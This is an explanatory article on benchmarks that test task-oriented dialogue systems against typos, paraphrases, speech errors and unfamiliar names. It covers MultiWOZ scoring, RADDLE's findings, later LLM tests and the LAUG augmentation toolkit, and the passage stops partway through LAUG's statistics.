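# Benchmarks that test dialogue systems on noisy and unfamiliar user input

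## What do these benchmarks test, and how are their scores read?

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that helps a user complete a task, such as booking a train or finding a hotel, over several turns of conversation. Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant all do this kind of work. Researchers usually test such a system on held-out conversations, which come from the same collection as the training data but were not used in training. These conversations tend to be clean, with full sentences, correct spelling and familiar names. Real users mistype, hesitate, change their minds and ask for places that aren't in the training data. Researchers call this difference between training data and real use a distribution shift. Several groups have built benchmarks that imitate it by making controlled changes to the user's words, called perturbations, and measuring how far performance falls.

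### A train booking, step by step

Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, reprint a conversation from MultiWOZ, one of the most widely used dialogue datasets. A user wants a train that arrives at Birmingham New Street by 16:15. The system asks for the day, and the user types, "I would like to leave Friday from Cambridge." The system offers train TR2716, which leaves at 13:01, arrives at 15:44 and costs 75.10 pounds. The user books it for three people and receives a reference number.

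The intent is what the user wants done in an utterance, which here is finding and booking a train. Slots are the details the task needs, and a slot's value is what the user gives for it. For example, the slot "departure" has the value "Cambridge". The belief state is all the values given so far. After the first request, it holds two values, the destination and the arrival time. The Friday sentence adds two more, and the party of three brings the total to five.

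*RADDLE* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020), which introduces one such benchmark, describes the traditional design as four modules that run in sequence. A language understanding module extracts the intent and slot values from the Friday sentence. A state tracker combines these with the earlier turns to infer the belief state, a step called dialogue state tracking. The system uses the belief state to query a timetable database, and a policy module selects the next action, in this case offering TR2716. Finally, a generation module turns that action into an English sentence. A mistake in one module can cause errors in the later ones. For example, if the tracker stores the wrong departure station, the database returns the wrong trains and the system fluently offers the user one of them.

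A single language model can also do all four jobs by writing the belief state, the action and the reply in turn as one sequence of text. *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2020) is an early example, built on GPT-2.

### One sentence, altered seven ways

A correct system outputs two slot values for the Friday sentence, "day: Friday" and "departure: Cambridge". The table shows how typical perturbations change the sentence.

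| Perturbation | The user's sentence | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Friday suits me, and I'll be setting off from Cambridge. | Same |
| Typo | I would like to leave Friday from Cambrigde. | Same |
| Abbreviation | I would like to leave Fri from Cambridge. | Same |
| Hesitation | I would like to, um, leave Friday from, uh, Cambridge. | Same |
| Self-correction | I would like to leave Friday from London, sorry, Cambridge. | Same |
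| Misrecognised speech | I would like to leave Friday from cane bridge. | Same, if the user's meaning counts |
| Unseen name | I would like to leave Friday from Penzance. | Departure becomes Penzance |

The first five rows are invariance tests, in which the input changes but the correct answer does not. The last row is a directional test, in which the correct answer changes in a known way. Both terms come from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which adapted them from software engineering for CheckList, a general method of testing language models.

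The same edit can be an invariance test for one task and a directional test for another. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets to airlines and expected the predicted sentiment to stay the same, since a complaint about a flight to Denver is as negative as one about a flight to San Jose. Google's commercial sentiment model failed that test 20.8% of the time. In a booking system, the same swap should change the output because the customer is asking to go to a different city.

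Benchmarks differ in how they score misrecognised speech. Peng and colleagues expect a robust system to recover what the user meant, even when the speech recogniser has turned "what's available" into "once available". In *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) instead allow the answer key to follow the transcript. Their recogniser transcribed "leicester" as "lester", and under their rule a wrongly transcribed value like this can become the correct answer. A model that restores the original name would do well under the first rule and badly under the second.

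Ribeiro and colleagues point out that invariance and directional tests need no labels because they compare a model's outputs on the original and perturbed inputs. This saves labeling work, but a model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes an invariance test. Most dialogue benchmarks have labels, so they can also check whether the answers are correct. Consistent JGA, for instance, counts a turn only if the model tracks both the original and the perturbed version correctly.

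All seven edits are natural perturbations, meaning that a person chose the type of change in advance, because users do such things, and applied it without looking at any particular model. To make an adversarial example, someone instead searches for an edit that makes a given model fail, often by querying the model many times or by using its gradients, which show which small changes would alter the output most. Li, Yavuz and colleagues (2020), in *CoCo*, object that sentences found this way are often unnatural. The results also measure something different, which is how badly a model can fail when someone looks for a weakness.

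These tests are classified by how their inputs are made, not by how tricky the sentences look. Liu and colleagues write that they insert self-corrections into slot values to fool the models, but they draw the false value from the same slot without consulting any model, so every system faces the same test. A test set can also be "natural" without matching how often errors occur in real use. One with a typo in every sentence contains far more typos than most users produce, so a ten-point drop on it does not predict a ten-point drop in service.

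### From right answers to a score

Intent accuracy, the simplest measure, is the share of utterances for which the system names the right intent. It works poorly when one utterance carries several intents and slot values and the system finds only some of them. Researchers score these cases with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's outputs that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct values that it found). Suppose a system reads the Friday sentence and outputs the right day, the right departure and a destination that the sentence doesn't mention. Precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. Liu and colleagues compute F1 over whole dialogue acts, which are intents together with their slots and values.

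Joint goal accuracy (JGA) is much harsher. A turn scores 1 if the predicted belief state matches the correct one exactly and 0 otherwise, and JGA is the average over all turns. Since the belief state accumulates, an early mistake stays in it. If the user in the train dialogue types "Birmnigham New Street" in the first turn and the tracker therefore leaves the destination blank, every turn scores 0, even if the tracker makes no other error.

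| Turn | New details from the user | Tracker's belief state | New details right? | Whole state right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Birmnigham New Street, 16:15 | 16:15 | No | No |
| 2 | Friday, Cambridge | 16:15, Friday, Cambridge | Yes | No |
| 3 | 3 people | 16:15, Friday, Cambridge, 3 people | Yes | No |

The typo lowers JGA from 100% to 0%, even though the tracker handled two of the three turns perfectly and ended with four of the five values correct.

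Real trackers show the same pattern. Dey, Kummara and Desarkar (2022), in *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking*, examined a tracker called SOM-DST on the 7,368 turns of the MultiWOZ test set. It got the whole belief state right at 3,912 turns, a JGA of 53%, and the new information right at 6,084, or 83%. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking*, found that the same tracker finished 642 of 999 test dialogues with a wrong belief state, and that it usually made its first error near the beginning. It returned to a correct state along the way in only 59 of those 642 dialogues. Because early errors carry forward like this, the JGA of 55.76% reported in *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* could be a record in 2020.

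Because errors carry over from turn to turn, a small drop in per-turn accuracy can cause a much larger drop in JGA. In a dialogue of seven user turns, about the average for MultiWOZ, a tracker that handles each turn correctly 95% of the time has an expected JGA of about 82%, assuming independent errors and no recoveries. If noise in every turn lowers per-turn accuracy by five points, to 90%, JGA falls by about fifteen points, to 67%. A drop in JGA is therefore a poor guide to how many sentences a model misread unless one also knows how many turns the benchmark perturbed, and how early.

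Other measures are more lenient than JGA, but they also have flaws. Slot accuracy checks each of MultiWOZ's 30 slots separately, and most of them are empty in any one conversation, so a tracker that outputs nothing scores about 81%. Dey and colleagues proposed Flexible Goal Accuracy, which gives partial credit to a turn whose only error was carried over from an earlier turn, and more credit the further back that error occurred. With their middle setting, the misspelt train dialogue would score 34%. They also asked 11 people whether they were satisfied with the tracking in 100 conversations. The ratings correlated at 0.33 with JGA and at 0.37 with the new measure, which is a small gain, and both correlations are fairly low. *A Two-dimensional Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking Evaluation Method using GPT-4* (2024) still calls JGA the standard metric. JGA's strictness can also be defended, because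 one wrong slot is enough to make a booking wrong.

Systems that produce whole replies need a further score, and the usual one is

Combined = (Inform + Success) × 0.5 + BLEU.

Inform is the percentage of dialogues in which the system's last offer in each domain, such as a particular train or hotel, fits the user's constraints. Success is the percentage in which it also supplied everything the user asked for, such as a phone number or a postcode. BLEU measures how much a reply's word sequences overlap with those of a human-written reply. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports 71.33 on Inform, 60.96 on Success and 18.9 on BLEU for its better baseline, which makes a Combined score of 85.0. The Combined score is not a percentage, since its scale runs to 200. One point of BLEU adds as much to it as two points of Success, although Success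 matters more to a user who needs a train. A good reply also loses BLEU points if it uses different words from the single reference.

Combined scores from different papers are rarely comparable. Nekvinda and Dušek found that 13 systems used five different ways of replacing names and numbers with placeholders before scoring. Of the replies that contained placeholders, only 17.5% were identical under all five. This problem affects robustness benchmarks less, because they measure the gap between one system's clean and noisy scores, both computed by the same script.

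### Why the clean data are so clean

MultiWOZ contains 10,438 typed conversations between a tourist and an information clerk in Cambridge, across seven domains such as trains, hotels and restaurants. Crowd workers played both parts, a setup called Wizard-of-Oz because a human stands in for the machine. ATIS (1990) contains conversations between airline customers and a help-desk operator. ATIS and SNIPS (2018) are both standard tests of intent and slot labelling. *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real World Noise* cites accuracies above 95% on both and describes their data as clean.

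User input in MultiWOZ is clean partly because of the instructions given to workers. Workers playing tourists were not planning real trips. They read a task description, with lines such as "The hotel should include free wifi", and typed requests that satisfied it. The description supplied the wording and every value the system would need, and the workers were not in a hurry or speaking over station noise. Budzianowski and colleagues introduced some changes of goal by setting constraints that no hotel or restaurant could meet, but the worker then read the alternative from the same description.

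During quality control, annotators reported confusing utterances, and the team corrected or deleted cases of very short utterances and missing turns. The validation and test sets contain only dialogues that fully completed their task. They also closely resemble the training data, so a model could do well on them by memorising slot values. Li and colleagues found that, for slots such as hotel names and train destinations, the training data already covered between 95.6% and 99.5% of the test values. Nekvinda and Dušek's count differs slightly, as they found no unseen slot-value pairs in the test set. They also traced 174 of the 1,000 test goals to the training or validation data.

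### An early demonstration

Tests with messier users go back at least to *Challenging Neural Dialogue Models with Natural Data* (2017), which studied how disfluencies such as hesitations and self-corrections affect a memory network that had scored 100% on clean restaurant dialogues. In *Effects of Naturalistic Variation in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, Ganhotra, Moore and colleagues (2020) considered such insertions artificial and instead picked nine patterns that suit task dialogues from a catalogue of 100 patterns in human conversation. In one, the user checks whether the system can help before making the request; in another, the user tells the system it has misunderstood; in a third, the user says, "I'm not talking to you." They added turns based on these patterns to two existing test sets, left the training data unchanged, and scored only the replies already in the original dialogues.

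The first test set was SMD, a collection of conversations with an in-car assistant, scored by entity F1, which is F1 over the names and facts in the system's replies. A 2019 model called GLMP fell from 55.38 to 21.05, and another, BossNet, fell from 36.34 to 21.81. The second was bAbI, a set of synthetic restaurant bookings, where the share of dialogues with every reply correct fell from 88.5% to 12.7% for GLMP and from 67.2% to 37.9% for BossNet. GLMP's share of correct individual replies on bAbI fell much less, from 99.2% to 87.2%. As with JGA, a modest error rate per turn is enough to put at least one error in most conversations.

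Much of GLMP's collapse on SMD comes from one pattern, in which the user asks the assistant to say more about what it can do. Ganhotra and colleagues also added the patterns one at a time, and this one alone lowered GLMP's score to 27.61, while each of the other seven left it above 50. The number of dialogues affected does not explain the difference, since a pattern in which the user only says "ok" or "thank you" after a clarification was added to nearly as many (139, compared with 151) and barely lowered the score. But questions about capabilities roughly doubled the average dialogue length, from 5.35 utterances to 10.32, and the assistant's answers introduced new names. Long histories and unfamiliar names seem to have hurt the model more than the conversational behavior itself.

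Ganhotra and colleagues did not change the wording of the original sentences in either test set, so these figures don't measure how systems handle typos or paraphrased requests. Peng and colleagues also criticized benchmarks that assume a "perfect" user, but they reworded the sentences.

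## How is RADDLE built, and what did it find?

RADDLE tests two abilities that a new dialogue system needs at launch: learning a task from a few example conversations, and coping with users who don't talk like those examples. Peng and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, presented it at the ACL conference in 2021. Their December 2020 preprint contains several detailed tables that the conference version omits, and some of them change how the main results should be read.

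### Fifty training dialogues and five noisy test sets

Four of RADDLE's domains come from MultiWOZ: attractions, trains, hotels and restaurants. Each has 50 training dialogues, which Peng and colleagues considered a realistic number for a user to provide. The test sets contain 100 dialogues for attractions and 200 for each of the other three. A separate model learns each domain.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rewrote the user's side of the test dialogues. Each worker saw one user turn and the conversation before it, and wrote four new versions of the turn: a paraphrase, a wordier version, a shorter version and a version with typos. If the turn contained slot values, the worker had to repeat them exactly. Peng and colleagues accepted only workers in the United States with an approval rate of at least 90%, and paid 50 cents per turn.

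To produce speech errors, Peng and colleagues converted the user's sentences to audio with a text-to-speech service, added background noise, and turned the result back into text with a speech recogniser. They aimed for a word error rate (WER) of 30%. WER is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken.

Peng and colleagues print an example in which a tourist asks about a Cambridge college:

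| Version | The user's sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | Can i have the postcode and address for that college? |
| Paraphrase | Will you please give me postcode and address of that college? |
| Shorter | Give me address and postcode. |
| Typos | Plz tell me addr and postcode of that college. |
| Speech errors | Can i have the postcard and address for that college? |

The wordier versions sometimes add content. Earlier in the same example, the original user tells the system that the entrance fee doesn't matter, while the wordier user also asks, "does paying the fee give me something extra?" The system's reply is the same in both versions and doesn't answer the question.

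Workers did not always keep the slot values either. *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared the slot words in each version of 861 RADDLE user turns with the original. The wording of the values had changed in 18% of cases in the wordier versions, 20% in the paraphrases, 21% in the shorter versions, 28% in the speech versions and 39% in the versions with typos. One worker changed "the cheap one" to "the inexpensive place", which a good tracker should still understand. Another changed "a ticket for one" to "book a ticket for me", which only implies the number of passengers. Some of the loss on RADDLE's paraphrases therefore comes from altered values rather than new phrasing around them.

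### The main results

Peng and colleagues tested three systems. DAMD is a modular system with a neural network for each module. GPT-2 is OpenAI's general-purpose language model from 2019, which they fine-tuned on the 50 dialogues. SOLOIST is a similar language model that was also trained on large collections of dialogues before the fine-tuning, so comparing it with GPT-2 shows what that extra training adds. The scores are averages over the four domains.

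| Test set | DAMD, JGA | DAMD, Combined | GPT-2, JGA | GPT-2, Combined | SOLOIST, JGA | SOLOIST, Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.18 | 48.99 | 40.52 | 67.36 | 53.17 | 76.13 |
| Paraphrase | 6.75 | 44.13 | 31.36 | 62.72 | 40.27 | 64.89 |
| Shorter | 5.78 | 42.93 | 28.82 | 59.44 | 37.18 | 63.61 |
| Wordier | 7.08 | 42.56 | 30.40 | 54.16 | 38.21 | 65.71 |
| Typos | 5.33 | 42.58 | 22.31 | 54.15 | 22.73 | 57.77 |
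| Speech errors | 9.10 | 45.94 | 31.41 | 65.95 | 36.81 | 70.48 |

Every system does worse on every noisy test set, and typos lower JGA the most. Peng and colleagues report that typos lower both JGA and Combined score by 10 to 20 points. That fits GPT-2, which loses 18 and 13 points, but SOLOIST loses 30 points of JGA. DAMD loses fewer than 10 points on either measure, mainly because its JGA was only 14% to begin with.

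SOLOIST's extra training also did little to help it track misspelt text. It beat GPT-2 by 12.7 points of JGA on the original dialogues, but by only 0.4 on those with typos. A version of SOLOIST with adversarial training scored about two points higher on average across all of RADDLE's tests, but its JGA on typos was still 23.30.

In the preprint, Peng and colleagues write that speech errors affect SOLOIST less than changes in wording do. This is true of the Combined score, where SOLOIST loses 5.7 points to speech errors and between 10.4 and 18.4 to the other changes. But speech errors lower its JGA by 16.4 points, more than paraphrases (12.9), wordier sentences (15.0) or shorter ones (16.0). Only typos lower it more.

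Even the difference in Combined score may be smaller than it looks. SOLOIST's domain-by-domain results in the preprint average to a Combined score of 79.2 on the original dialogues, compared with 76.13 in the main table. At 30% WER, they average to 68.0, a loss of 11.2 points. By the same calculation, wordier sentences lower the score by 12.8 points, so speech errors are still the mildest change, but by only 1.6 points.

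Peng and colleagues also tested SOLOIST at a lower WER of 20%, where its Combined score averages 72.9, about halfway between its scores on clean text and at 30% WER. The effect differs by domain. The Success rate for restaurants falls from 53% on clean text to 44.5% at 20% WER and 37.5% at 30%, while for trains it falls from 68.2% to 67.2% and 62.6%. They note that modern recognisers usually have single-digit error rates in quiet surroundings, and speculate that a system trained on text could work in a smart speaker at home but would struggle in a car. They report no results at a single-digit error rate.

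### Why a few altered turns cost so much

The preprint also includes an experiment in which Peng and colleagues replaced 10%, 50% or 80% of the test set with rewritten examples. With 10% replaced, SOLOIST's average JGA fell from 53.2 to 45.0 for paraphrases and to 32.8 for typos. With 80% replaced, it fell to 40.2 for paraphrases and 22.8 for typos. For all four kinds of rewriting, replacing 10% caused between 63% and 67% of the loss that replacing 80% caused.

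One reason is that errors accumulate, as in the misspelt train booking. SOLOIST rereads the whole conversation at every turn, including any sentence that it has already misread. Suppose that someone replaces each user turn with probability p, independently of the others, and that every replaced turn causes an error that stays in the belief state. At turn t, a dialogue has escaped replacement so far with probability (1 − p)^t, so the share of dialogues with an error is

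1 − (1 − p)^t.

With p = 0.1, the share is 10% at the first turn, 19% at the second and 52% at the seventh. It averages 33% over the seven turns, more than three times the share of turns that were replaced. This is only an illustration, since real trackers handle many altered sentences correctly and sometimes recover from a mistake.

RADDLE's test dialogues also average fewer than seven user turns. The preprint's percentages imply about 3,360 user turns in 700 dialogues, or just under five each. The table compares the illustration for both lengths with SOLOIST's measured fall in JGA as a share of its clean score.

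| Share replaced | Illustration, seven turns | Illustration, five turns | Measured fall, paraphrases | Measured fall, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 26% | 15% | 38% |
| 50% | 86% | 81% | 23% | 55% |
| 80% | 96% | 95% | 24% | 57% |

The measured damage rises quickly and then levels off, as in the illustration, but it rises even faster. The result for typos at 10% is especially hard to explain by accumulation. SOLOIST lost 38% of its JGA, but it should have lost only about 26% even if every altered turn had ruined the rest of its dialogue. Accumulation is therefore probably only part of the explanation. The altered turns may have come early in their dialogues, where they do more damage, or the experiment may have altered more than 10% of the turns. Peng and colleagues say only that they replaced part of the corpus with randomly sampled examples, which doesn't show whether either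 happened.

In the same experiment, SOLOIST's average JGA with 80% replaced is 40.2 for paraphrases, 37.1 for shorter sentences, 38.2 for wordier ones and 22.8 for typos, all within about 0.1 of the scores in the main table. Either the main results also come from a test set with 80% replaced, or replacing the last fifth makes almost no difference. In both cases, the main results reflect users who write unusually in nearly every turn. The 10% condition is closer to a user who makes an occasional typo, and it still lowers SOLOIST's JGA by 20 points.

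Peng and colleagues conclude that state tracking is the weak point and that SOLOIST chooses its actions and words fairly robustly, because its BLEU scores hardly change. With 80% of the text replaced by versions with typos, average BLEU falls only from 11.9 to 10.7. But BLEU is weak evidence of this robustness, because SOLOIST writes placeholders for names and numbers, so a reply that offers the wrong hotel can contain the same words as one that offers the right hotel. The Success rate, which depends on the offer, falls from 44% to 23% for hotels and from 53% to 24% for restaurants.

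Trains are an exception. In the same condition, JGA for trains falls from 60.5% to 19.4%, but Success only falls from 68.2% to 61.1%. A system with the wrong belief state at about four turns out of five should not book the right train this often. SOLOIST may correct many errors before its final offer, or the scoring may be lenient for trains.

### Unfamiliar names and unrelated requests

RADDLE's fifth domain, Reminder, tests systems on names and values absent from the training data. Peng and colleagues generated dialogues with a user simulator, randomly replaced the slot values with new ones, and hired workers to rewrite the results in more varied language. The domain has 50 training examples and 400 test examples. GPT-2 reached a JGA of 28.28% and an intent accuracy of 51.29%, while SOLOIST reached 69.05% and 96.98%. GPT-2 could handle new names and times to some extent but mostly failed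 on days.

It's hard to tell how much of this, if any, is due to the unfamiliar values, because there is no Reminder test with familiar ones to compare with. SOLOIST's 69% is higher than its clean score in any of the four MultiWOZ domains, the best of which is 67% for restaurants.

In the preprint, Peng and colleagues remark that string matching, a much simpler method that looks for known values in the user's sentence, would reach nearly 100% on this task. They conclude that SOLOIST's score isn't enough to call it robust to unseen entities. The conference version omits this remark and attributes SOLOIST's advantage over GPT-2 to its training on dialogues.

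The last test adds out-of-domain utterances to the attraction dialogues. In the paper's example, a user discussing a college suddenly suggests going outside for a walk. The system should recognise that this is outside its task and steer the user back. Peng and colleagues took such utterances from DSTC and Stanford, two collections of task dialogues, and from Reddit and Twitter. They varied the number of out-of-domain examples in the training data and scored detection by F1.

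| Source of the test utterances | GPT-2, 10% in training | SOLOIST, 10% in training | GPT-2, 50% in training | SOLOIST, 50% in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSTC | 94.54 | 97.60 | 99.48 | 99.74 |
| Stanford | 42.79 | 77.40 | 90.46 | 98.86 |
| Reddit | 32.56 | 47.66 | 69.12 | 91.13 |
| Twitter | 37.10 | 38.74 | 76.39 | 94.99 |

The training examples came from DSTC, so the DSTC row measures detection of a familiar kind of unrelated utterance, and the other rows are a better test. At the 10% level, SOLOIST found only 31% of the Reddit utterances, although 98% of what it flagged was out of domain. SOLOIST's F1 of 96.18 in the main results is the average of its four scores at the 50% level, so a developer who could supply only a few unrelated examples should expect much worse results.

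Peng and colleagues also write that SOLOIST beats GPT-2 by over 20 points on both Reddit and Twitter at the 50% level, but the lead is 22 points on Reddit and just under 19 on Twitter.

### The leaderboard and its average

RADDLE was meant to be an ongoing competition. Researchers would run their systems on the test data and upload the results to a website, which would score every submission the same way. Peng and colleagues also promised regular human evaluation of the best entries. It is unclear whether the website still accepts submissions. In September 2026, Microsoft's publication page for the RADDLE paper had the abstract but no leaderboard or results.

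RADDLE ranked systems by a plain average of 16 scores, although JGA, Combined score, intent accuracy and F1 are not on the same scale. SOLOIST averages 59.09 and GPT-2 averages 47.46. The two Reminder scores account for 46% of SOLOIST's lead, even though string matching would nearly solve the tracking part of that domain. The average is weak evidence of which system copes better with typos.

Peng and colleagues also cite two public competitions, the eighth and ninth Dialog System Technology Challenges, as evidence that noise matters outside the benchmark. In both, systems completed fewer tasks with human users than with recorded test data. In the eighth, the drop was smallest for the winning system, the only one built on GPT-2. By the ninth, most of the leading systems used pre-trained models, but their task completion still dropped substantially. Peng and colleagues attribute this to noisy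 input, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because human users also react to the system's mistakes, which recorded users cannot do.

### What later researchers did with the data

Researchers have also used the rewritten sentences to test slot filling, the task of marking which words in a single sentence are slot values. In an early example, *PSSAT* (2022), a model scored an F1 of 95.8 on RADDLE's original sentences and between 81.5 and 87.5 on four noisy versions. Slot filling has no belief state, so mistakes cannot carry over from one turn to the next.

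This line of work also helps to answer the objection that RADDLE's systems might fail for lack of data, since they are trained on only 50 dialogues. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained slot-filling models on 56,119 clean utterances from the same four domains. Five annotators then labeled the noisy versions of the 861 test sentences by hand, so that the labels were still correct when the noise changed a slot value. A model with simple word vectors scored 95.8 on clean text, 88.1 on paraphrases, 85.9 on shorter sentences, 82.2 on wordier ones, 82.1 on speech errors and 64.3 on typos. Replacing the word vectors with BERT, a pre-trained language model, raised the score on typos only to 67.6. Even with far more training data than RADDLE provides, the models remained weak on typos, though the losses on paraphrases were fairly small.

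Liu, Wang and colleagues also give a practical reason for using rewritten sentences instead of real ones. When a real user types something garbled, nobody has the clean sentence the user would otherwise have typed, and no user supplies the same request with each kind of noise. Paired versions of a request let researchers measure how much each change lowers a system's performance. However, Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sentences written by paid workers may differ from those of real users.

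Other researchers used RADDLE's noisy sentences to test new training methods. *DemoNSF* (2023) reports that three generative models, GPT-2, BART and T5, lost between 33% and 41% on typos and between 14% and 22% on speech errors. *Noise-BERT* (2024) also uses these sentences.

In *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked two of OpenAI's large language models, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, to extract the slot values from 30 RADDLE sentences of each type. They compared these models with others fine-tuned for the task, including PSSAT. In a further test, they used software to add noise to ten example sentences, then put them in ChatGPT's prompt with their correct slot values. The scores are F1.

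| Sentences | PSSAT, fine-tuned | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with ten noisy examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.42 | 43.09 | 71.43 | 68.21 |
| Paraphrase | 91.54 | 38.42 | 55.56 | 58.82 |
| Shorter | 89.73 | 40.12 | 65.54 | 73.02 |
| Wordier | 85.82 | 37.18 | 55.56 | 61.77 |
| Typos | 68.34 | 34.26 | 40.65 | 65.04 |
| Speech errors | 85.65 | 39.34 | 60.00 | 70.56 |

ChatGPT scored 25 points below PSSAT on clean text because it had seen no examples of how this dataset labels slots. Typos lowered its score by another 31 points, slightly more than they lowered PSSAT's. Dong and colleagues suggest that a misspelling changes the slot value itself, and that wordy sentences lead ChatGPT to mark too many words as slot values.

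The ten examples helped most with typos, raising ChatGPT's score by 24 points. But ten clean examples raised it by 18 points, to 58.73, so most of the improvement came from demonstrating the task rather than the noise. Part of ChatGPT's apparent weakness to typos was probably uncertainty about what the task required.

Thirty sentences are too few to compare scores closely. With the noisy examples in its prompt, ChatGPT scored higher on shorter sentences and on speech errors than on the originals, which is unlikely to reflect a real advantage. Some of the fine-tuned models differ by only 0.03 points on clean text. A gap that small is hard to produce with 30 sentences, so Dong and colleagues may have scored those models on a larger set. They also conclude that "open-source" language models have limited robustness, although neither OpenAI model was open source.

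RADDLE changes one thing at a time, but a real message may contain several kinds of noise at once. Dong and colleagues therefore built mixed tests from SNIPS, using software to add typos, speech-like word errors and irrelevant extra sentences. ChatGPT scored 59.65 on the clean sentences, 42.11 with typos, 34.83 with speech errors and 45.61 with irrelevant additions. It scored between 26.38 and 31.03 with two kinds of noise together, and 26.11 with all three. The third kind therefore lowered the score little further, and the combined loss of 34 points was much smaller than 56 points, the sum of the three separate losses. Adding examples to the prompt raised the score with all three kinds of noise to at most 30.67.

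These results date from 2023, and both OpenAI models are long out of date. Work on newer end-to-end systems has used RADDLE mainly for its small training sets. *SGP-TOD* (2023) introduced a method that gives a language model a written description of the task and no training dialogues. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025), a thesis that includes this method, reports a Combined score of 104.03 for GPT-3.5 on the attraction dialogues, against 88.40 for SOLOIST with 50 training dialogues. For trains, the scores were 88.77 and 82.69. This comparison shows that a prompted model can do without the 50 examples, but because it uses the original dialogues, it doesn't show how well the model handles the rewritten turns.

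## How can a program add noise to a user's words without making the labels wrong?

RADDLE's workers often changed slot values despite instructions to keep them, so some of its labels no longer fit the noisy sentences. LAUG (language understanding augmentation) is a software toolkit that adds noise and produces a matching label at the same time. Liu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Huawei, presented it at the ACL conference in 2021. They acknowledged that conversations with real users would be more realistic but found them too costly to collect on a large scale. Software can alter a whole dataset, including the training set.

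LAUG tests only the language understanding module. A model reads one user turn and the two utterances before it, then outputs the domain, intent, and slots with their values. Each turn gets its own score, so errors don't accumulate as they do in JGA. LAUG's losses in F1 therefore look much smaller than RADDLE's losses in JGA, and the two are not directly comparable.

### One request through four generators

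LAUG has four generators, each for a different kind of noise. Liu and colleagues show what each one does to the same request for a train:

| Generator | The user's sentence | Departure, destination, arrival time |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | I'm leaving from Leicester and should arrive in Cambridge by 13:45. | Leicester, Cambridge, 13:45 |
| Word perturbation | I'm leaving from Leicester and in arrive should Cambridge by 06:54. | Leicester, Cambridge, 06:54 |
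| Paraphrasing | Departing from Leicester and going to Cambridge. I need to arrive by 13:45. | Leicester, Cambridge, 13:45 |
| Speech recognition | I'm leaving from lester and should arrive in Cambridge by thirteen forty five. | lester, Cambridge, thirteen forty five |
| Disfluency | Well, you know, … should arrive in King's College, sorry, I mean Cambridge by 13:45. | Leicester, Cambridge, 13:45 |

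The word perturbation generator extends an older method called EDA ("easy data augmentation"), which replaces random words with synonyms, inserts words, swaps them or deletes them. It makes about one edit for every ten words, or roughly one edit for this request. LAUG never applies these four edits to slot values, so the original label stays correct. In the example, the program swapped "should" and "in". A fifth edit replaces a slot value with an unseen one from a database or the web and puts the new value in the label, which is how 13:45 became 06:54. None of the five edits misspells a word, so LAUG has no equivalent of RADDLE's typos.

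The paraphrasing generator works from the label instead of the original sentence. It uses SC-GPT, a language model fine-tuned to turn a dialogue act into a sentence. Given a dialogue act y, SC-GPT writes a sentence x of K tokens (words or parts of words) with probability

P(x | y) = P(x₁ | y) × P(x₂ | x₁, y) × … × P(x_K | x₁, …, x_{K−1}, y).

SC-GPT generates each token based on the label and the tokens before it, so the sentence should fit the label, but the model can still leave out a detail or alter a name. LAUG searches the sentence for each slot value using fuzzy matching, which also accepts similar strings, and restores the original value where SC-GPT changed it. It then discards any paraphrase with missing or extra information.

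Users also tend to leave out what they have already said. Someone who has asked for a train may then say only "Yes, to Cambridge". Liu and colleagues therefore added a marker to the label whenever the user brought up a domain for the first time. After fine-tuning, SC-GPT wrote an average of 15.96 tokens for labels with the marker and 12.67 without it.

Like RADDLE, LAUG simulates speech errors by converting the sentence to audio and back to text. It uses gTTS for the audio and DeepSpeech2 for the transcript. Errors can occur anywhere, so the program must find each slot value again in the transcript. It finds times and other numbers by looking for their spoken forms, and misheard names by fuzzy matching. The matching library's basic score is twice the number of matching letters divided by the total number of letters in both strings. "Leicester" has nine letters, "lester" has six, and all six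 match, so the score is 2 × 6 / 15 = 0.8. This is above LAUG's threshold of 0.7 for speech, so "lester" becomes the departure in the new label. The threshold for paraphrases is 0.9.

The fourth generator adds four kinds of disfluency:

| Kind | Example | What LAUG inserts |
|---|---|---|
| Filled pause | I want to um go to uh Cambridge. | A filler word |
| Repeat | I, I want to go to, go to Cambridge. | A copy of the preceding words |
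| Restart | I just I want to go to Cambridge. | A false start at the beginning |
| Repair | I want to go to Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge. | A wrong value and a phrase that retracts it |

A neural network chooses where the pauses and repeats go. Liu and colleagues trained it on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations in which annotators had marked the disfluencies. They also drew the filler words, false starts and correction phrases from Switchboard, in proportion to how often speakers used them. A repair leaves the right value in place, so the label does not change. LAUG also treats each slot value as a single word and inserts nothing inside it, so it never produces "King's, um, College", which a real speaker might say.

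### How much the sentences change

Liu and colleagues measured how much each generator had altered the MultiWOZ test set. They also took 1,000 sentences from each noisy version and asked annotators whether each sentence was reasonable and correctly labeled.

| Generator | Words changed | Slot values changed | Sentence reasonable | Label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word perturbation | 16.0% | 36.3% | 95.2% | 97.0% |
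| Paraphrasing | 74.4% | 13.3% | 97.1% | 97.7% |
| Speech recognition | 14.5% | 40.8% | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| Disfluency | 30.4% | 0.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% |

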